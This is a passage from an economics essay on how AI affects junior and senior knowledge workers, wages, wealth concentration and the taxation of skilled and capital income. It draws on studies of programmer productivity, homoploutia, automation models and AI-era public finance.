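That would be a problem for the version of the third-factor theory in which people with new ideas are the scarce input. If the biologist already has more hypotheses than she can test, another hypothesis adds little. She may need more technicians or equipment, which are ordinary labour and capital. But a longer list makes it more valuable to know which hypotheses to test first, and few people may be good at that.

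### Beginners and experienced workers

If people become good at checking and choosing through experience, AI should help experienced workers more than beginners. The evidence from programmers is mixed. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions to open-source projects. They estimated that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, and that experienced programmers received nearly all the gain. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, beginners used AI in 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for experienced programmers, but saw no significant benefit.

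He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, although managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained the most. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers. The studies may disagree because they cover different tools, as Daniotti and colleagues' estimates stop before agents became common. They also measure different things, since a less active developer on GitHub may be a senior engineer who spends most of her time in meetings.

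Even if AI helps younger and older workers equally, it can reduce demand for one of them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. If young people's employment in the least exposed occupations had grown by 5 per cent, for example, a 13 per cent relative decline would mean that it fell by about 9 per cent in the most exposed ones.

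Interest rates rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring of beginners even without AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. But a firm short of money might also stop training new programmers while continuing to hire salespeople, and the comparison does not control for that.

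Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 per cent. But in online labour markets, demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent, and demand for beginners fell even in work that AI complements. Danish employers may have adopted AI differently, or the American decline may have other causes. All these results date from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show the effect of the improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic measured in 2026.

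If AI is dividing knowledge workers by seniority, a model that puts all graduates in one category will not show it. A new programmer and her manager may have the same degree, but AI can do much of her work and creates more work for him to check. This division might not last. The experienced programmers of ten years from now will all come from today's beginners, so if firms hire fewer beginners now, experienced programmers will become scarcer unless AI can do their work by then. A firm that trains beginners risks losing them to competitors, so it may hire too few even if it foresees the shortage.

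### What has happened to pay

The three classifications differ most clearly in their predictions about pay, but these studies contain little evidence on pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many young people they employed, with little change in pay. That is compatible with AI replacing beginners, since firms are often reluctant to cut wages and may stop hiring instead. The very large pay packages that AI companies offer to top researchers fit better with treating skilled workers as a scarce third factor, but very few people receive such offers.

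Average salaries could mislead because they can rise when lower-paid workers leave. Suppose a software firm employs ten beginners at $80,000 and ten experienced programmers at $160,000, an average of $120,000. If five beginners leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to about $133,000 although nobody has had a raise. To find out whether experience has become scarcer, an economist would have to follow the same people over time and see whether experienced workers' pay grew faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

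## What the classification changes for inequality and taxation

Even a complete record of skilled workers' pay would not show how unequal people's incomes are, because many of these workers also receive income from shares. Suppose ten people divide the economy's income of 100. Eight pickers earn 5 each, a top researcher earns a salary of 40, and the owner of a robotics company receives 20 in profit.

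The table shows two ways this might change. In the first, AI takes over part of the researcher's work, and the 10 she loses becomes profit for companies that the pickers own through their pension fund. In the second, she keeps her salary and uses her savings to buy half of the owner's shares.

| | At first | Pension fund gains | Researcher buys shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pickers | 40 | 50 | 40 |
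| Researcher | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Owner | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Labour share, researcher counted as labour | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Labour share, researcher counted as capital | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The labour share falls when the pension fund gains, although incomes become more equal, and stays at 80 per cent when the researcher buys shares, although incomes become less equal. Counting her salary as capital income doesn't reveal either change in inequality, because the labour share is then 40 per cent in every column. To tell how inequality has changed, an economist would have to find out who owns the shares.

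### People with high pay and high capital income

The researcher who buys shares is an example of what Berman and Milanovic (2021) named "homoploutia", from the Greek words for "equal" and "wealth". Their paper, *Homoploutia*, measures it as the percentage of people in the top tenth by capital income who are also in the top tenth by labour income. If the two kinds of income were unrelated, the figure would be 10 per cent, which is what it was in the United States in 1950. It rose to about 25 per cent by the early 1960s, fell to 17 per cent by 1985 and reached about 30 per cent in 2018. The share of top capital earners who were in the *bottom* tenth by labour income fell from 19 per cent in 1985 to less than 10 per cent in 2019.

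The top tenth's share of total income rose from 37 to 47 per cent between 1986 and 2020. Berman and Milanovic calculated that it would have risen by about 2 percentage points less if the overlap had stayed at its 1986 level while everything else changed as it did. Keeping capital's share of income at its 1986 level instead made a difference of less than half a point. Most of the increase came from greater inequality within labour income and within capital income.

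The overlap grew almost exactly in step with labour income inequality. High earners may have saved and invested, as the researcher did, or people who already had wealth may have taken well-paid jobs. The data do not follow the same people over time, so they cannot separate these explanations. They also combine the incomes of couples, so an engineer without savings who marries an heir adds to the overlap.

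The overlap followed almost the same path from 1970 to 2000 whether Berman and Milanovic counted all business income as labour income or as capital income. Share options do not explain the rise in the overlap either, since the main figures count exercised options as pay and exclude capital gains.

### Automation and the return on wealth

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) gives capital's share of income a much larger role. In its model, automation raises the return on wealth, so fortunes grow faster.

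Households in the model save, but each year a fraction $p$ of them lose their whole fortune, for example because a business fails or an heir spends everything. Let $K$ be total capital and $H$ the present value of everyone's future wages. In the simplest version, which has no long-run growth, surviving households' total wealth has to grow just fast enough to replace the capital that others lose. If it grows at a rate $g$, then

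$$g\,(K+H) = pK, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = p\,\frac{K}{K+H} = p\,s_K,$$

where $s_K$ is capital's share of income after depreciation. If 5 per cent of fortunes disappear each year and capital's share is 20 per cent, surviving households' wealth grows by 1 per cent a year. If automation raises capital's share to 30 per cent, it grows by 1.5 per cent. Households will save that much only if they earn a higher return, so the return has to rise. The longer a fortune survives, the further it pulls ahead of the others.

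Counting skilled pay as capital income in this formula would be a mistake. An engineer's skill belongs in $H$, because nobody can buy more of it with last year's profits. In the economy of 100, the mistake would raise $s_K$ from 20 to 60 per cent and triple the predicted growth of fortunes.

Moll and colleagues then fitted a fuller version of the model, with risky investments, to the United States. They assumed that automation of routine jobs caused the whole fall in labour's share between 1980 and 2014. In the model, incomes in the top 0.1 per cent eventually rise by 55 per cent, while those below the median fall by 5 to 10 per cent. In 1980 the income needed to enter the top 0.1 per cent was about 3.5 times the income needed to enter the top 1 per cent. In the model this ratio rises to about 4.5, which accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the observed increase in inequality at the top. If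 part of the fall in labour's share is pay relabelled as capital income, automation explains less of that increase.

Berman and Milanovic's small estimate of the capital share's effect is consistent with this. In Moll and colleagues' model, a higher capital share raises inequality mainly by concentrating wealth. Berman and Milanovic's estimate would leave out that effect, because they held the share fixed but let capital income become as concentrated as it actually did.

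The two studies conflict more seriously over who is at the top. In Moll and colleagues' model, the highest incomes increasingly go to investors with low wages, whereas Berman and Milanovic found that top investors increasingly had high wages. Moll and colleagues accept that wages matter more at the top in the data than in their model, and suggest that other technologies raised top pay. Top incomes also change much more slowly in their model than they did in reality. Higher returns on wealth may therefore explain part of the change in top incomes, but high pay must explain part of it too.

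In tax records, capital income's share of the growth in top incomes depends on how owners' profits are classified. Capital income accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in the top 0.1 per cent's income between 1980 and 2012, but only about 30 per cent without income from S-corporations. In a second dataset, which also includes profits that companies retain, counting three-quarters of S-corporation income as labour income makes little difference.

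### What an heir receives

Suppose a researcher invests $300,000 of her salary in shares each year for 20 years and earns 5 per cent a year. She ends up with about $10 million. When she dies, her salary stops, but her heirs can receive about $500,000 a year from the shares without working.

Parents with high incomes from both labour and capital can pay for their children's education. Berman and Milanovic expect them to pass on both advantages, which would reduce social mobility. ProMarket (2021) describes the possible result as a "self-reproducing elite". It also notes that taxing such people is politically difficult because they are not idle heirs. In 2002 the best-paid fifth of American workers were twice as likely as the worst-paid fifth to work more than 50 hours a week.

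American tax law favours shares that pass to heirs. When the researcher dies, her heirs can treat the shares as if they had bought them at that day's price, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) found that estate tax, which might make up for this, took little from the very richest. Among the 400 or so wealthiest Americans, those who died married paid 0.8 per cent of their wealth in estate tax, and those who died single paid 7 per cent.

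### One job at several tax rates

The form of an engineer's income also affects how much tax she pays on it during her lifetime. Suppose her work brings in $100,000 on top of an already high income. The table uses the top US federal rates and leaves out state taxes and a special exemption for shares in some small companies. *Carried interest* is the share of an investment fund's profit that goes to its manager, so she would earn it if she ran a venture capital fund.

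| How she takes the $100,000 | Federal tax |
|---|---|
| Salary | About $40,000 |
| Profit from her own S-corporation | $37,000, or $29,600 if she qualifies for a deduction |
| Gain on shares in her own C-corporation, which she sells | About $39,800 |
| Gain on the same shares, which she keeps until she dies | $21,000 |
| Carried interest on investments held for over three years | $23,800 |

When an owner sells shares in her company, the total tax on the gain is almost the same as on a salary. Her own rate is only 23.8 per cent, but the company has already paid 21 per cent corporation tax on the profit behind the gain. Her advantage is that she can delay her part of the tax, or avoid it by never selling. A fund manager who takes carried interest, a share of the fund's gain, instead of a fee lowers her own tax without raising corporation tax, because the companies in the fund pay the same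 amount either way.

Company taxes change the comparison in other countries too. According to the OECD's *The taxation of labour vs capital income* (2023), governments almost always tax individuals' capital income less than their wages. Once the OECD includes taxes that companies pay, capital income still faces lower taxes than wages in many member countries, but higher taxes in others.

The richest American founders pay lower tax rates than highly paid employees. Balkir and colleagues compared all taxes with a broad measure of income for 2018 to 2020. The wealthiest 400 or so Americans paid 24 per cent, the whole population paid 30 per cent and the people with the highest labour incomes paid 45 per cent. The wealthiest group's companies paid little in dividends, so their owners owed little personal income tax unless they sold shares. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that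 such estimates rest on flawed methods and that tax rates rise with income once the methods are corrected.

### Splitting an owner's profit

Norway, Sweden and Finland have *dual income taxes*, with a low and fairly flat rate on capital income and progressive rates on labour income. Owner-managers could save a lot of tax by reporting their pay as profit, so these countries have used rules to split business income between the two. The tax authority treats a normal return on the capital in the business as capital income and taxes some or all of the remaining profit as labour income.

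If the engineer makes a profit of $500,000 from installing warehouse robots, a full split counts the $70,000 normal return on her equipment as capital income and the other $430,000 as labour income. At illustrative rates of 25 per cent on capital income and 50 per cent on labour income, she pays $232,500 in tax, compared with $125,000 if the whole profit were capital income.

The split counts all of the owner's economic rent as pay, even rent from an exclusive licence. That makes it a poor measure of skill but a reasonable tax rule, because a tax on rent would not drive her out of business. The rule must also cover the sale of the firm, or she could leave profits in the company and take them later as a capital gain.

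Such rules also need a definition of an active owner, which people can exploit. From 1992 to 2005, Norway split a company's profit only if its active owners held at least two-thirds of the shares, so some owners brought in passive shareholders to escape the rule. Norway then switched to an extra tax on shareholders' income above a normal return, which avoids having to decide who is a worker because it applies whether or not shareholders work in the company.

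### Taxing the people who build AI

In Jackson and Kanik's model, where engineers build AI that replaces coders, a tax on engineers can compensate the coders. How the tax should change as AI improves depends on what the tax is meant to achieve.

The table shows an economy with equal numbers of engineers and coders, who earn the same before AI. It assumes the two groups are equally important in making final goods and that engineers account for 80 per cent of the cost of AI. Productivity is 1 when firms start to use AI, and the transition ends in the last column.

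| Productivity of AI | 1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders' income before transfers | 50 | 35 | 25 | 17 |
| Engineers' income before tax | 50 | 71 | 100 | 150 |
| Tax rate that keeps coders at 50 | 0% | 21% | 25% | 22% |
| Tax rate that gives both groups equal incomes | 0% | 25% | 38% | 44% |

If the aim is to keep coders at their old level of consumption, the tax rate rises and then falls. Coders lose income quickly at first, but later their losses slow while engineers' incomes keep growing, so a smaller fraction of those incomes is enough. If the aim is to share the gains equally, the rate keeps rising because the wage gap between the two groups keeps widening.

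The first tax rate may not fall during the transition. If engineers accounted for only half the cost of AI, the transition would end before that rate peaked. Both rates are also higher when there are more coders for each engineer, so retraining coders makes compensation cheaper, even though it doesn't change the wage gap during the transition.

If one company makes all the AI, the government could tax its profit instead. Soon after firms start to use AI, this tax doesn't raise enough to cover the coders' losses. The company sells little AI at a small margin, so its profit is tiny, but competition from AI already lowers every coder's wage. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, the profit covers these losses only once AI is almost six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government also has to tax engineers.

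Engineers are better off after tax if the government caps the price of AI at the competitive level, because the economy produces more. Jackson and Kanik think a 100 per cent profit tax would have the same effect, but they have to assume that a company that keeps none of its profit would still choose the competitive level of output.

Jackson and Kanik's proposal treats skilled income as wages that the government can tax without changing anyone's behaviour. They assume that the number of engineers is fixed and that none of them works less, emigrates or takes pay in another form. If engineers received a third of their income as gains on shares they had not sold, a tax on the rest would have to be about 38 per cent instead of 25 to raise the same amount at the peak. However, Jackson and Kanik say the tax could also fall on the owners of computing power and other scarce inputs to AI.

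### Taxing spending, rents and AI's capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, start from a different problem, which is that taxes on labour raise less as labour's share of income shrinks. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a fraction of output, is

$$\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s},$$

where $s$ is labour's share and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax reduces their pay. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. In the economy of 100, the limit is 57 if the tax reaches skilled workers' income and 33 if they can take all of it as profit. The tax authority's definition of labour income therefore changes how much money is available, whichever definition economists use.

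Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption before taxing capital. A constant tax of 25 per cent on spending is equivalent to a tax of 20 per cent on wages and on the wealth people already have. Unlike a tax on the normal return to capital, it does not penalise people for saving. They would add taxes on capital's normal return at this stage only if evasion or other practical problems limited how much a consumption tax could raise.

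A consumption tax also avoids the need to classify an engineer's income. She pays the same tax whether she spends her salary, her profit, the proceeds of selling her shares or money borrowed against them. But the tax doesn't apply to wealth she keeps for her heirs until they spend it, and it doesn't address the control that large shareholdings give.

Korinek and Lockwood also favour heavy taxes on economic rents, such as income from land, radio spectrum or monopoly. In their model, people differ in how productive their labour is, and the higher pay for exceptional skill is labour income rather than rent. If skill were a scarce third factor in fixed supply, the same argument would support a high tax on its rent.

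It is hard to tax the rent without also taxing the return on training. The engineer whose doctorate raised her pay by $20,000 a year needed about $13,800 of that to make the training worthwhile. A tax of up to 31 per cent of the premium would fall only on her rent, if we ignore any tax she would have paid on the earnings she gave up. A higher tax would discourage people like her from training, and no tax authority can observe each person's limit.

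Capital becomes the main thing to tax only in a later stage, when AI systems own most capital and use much of its output for their own purposes. People's spending is then too small a share of the economy to tax. In the simplest version of the model, the government should tax AI-owned capital each year at the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. Under other standard assumptions, the tax is about 11 per cent. The calculation doesn't include skilled workers' pay, because people no longer earn anything from work.

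Before either stage, Korinek and Lockwood suggest spreading ownership of AI companies, for example through public funds that hold their shares. This would work like the pickers' pension fund, where incomes became more equal as the labour share fell. But a fund would earn an unusually high return only if AI turned out to be more profitable than investors expected, or if the companies gave it shares for less than they were worth.
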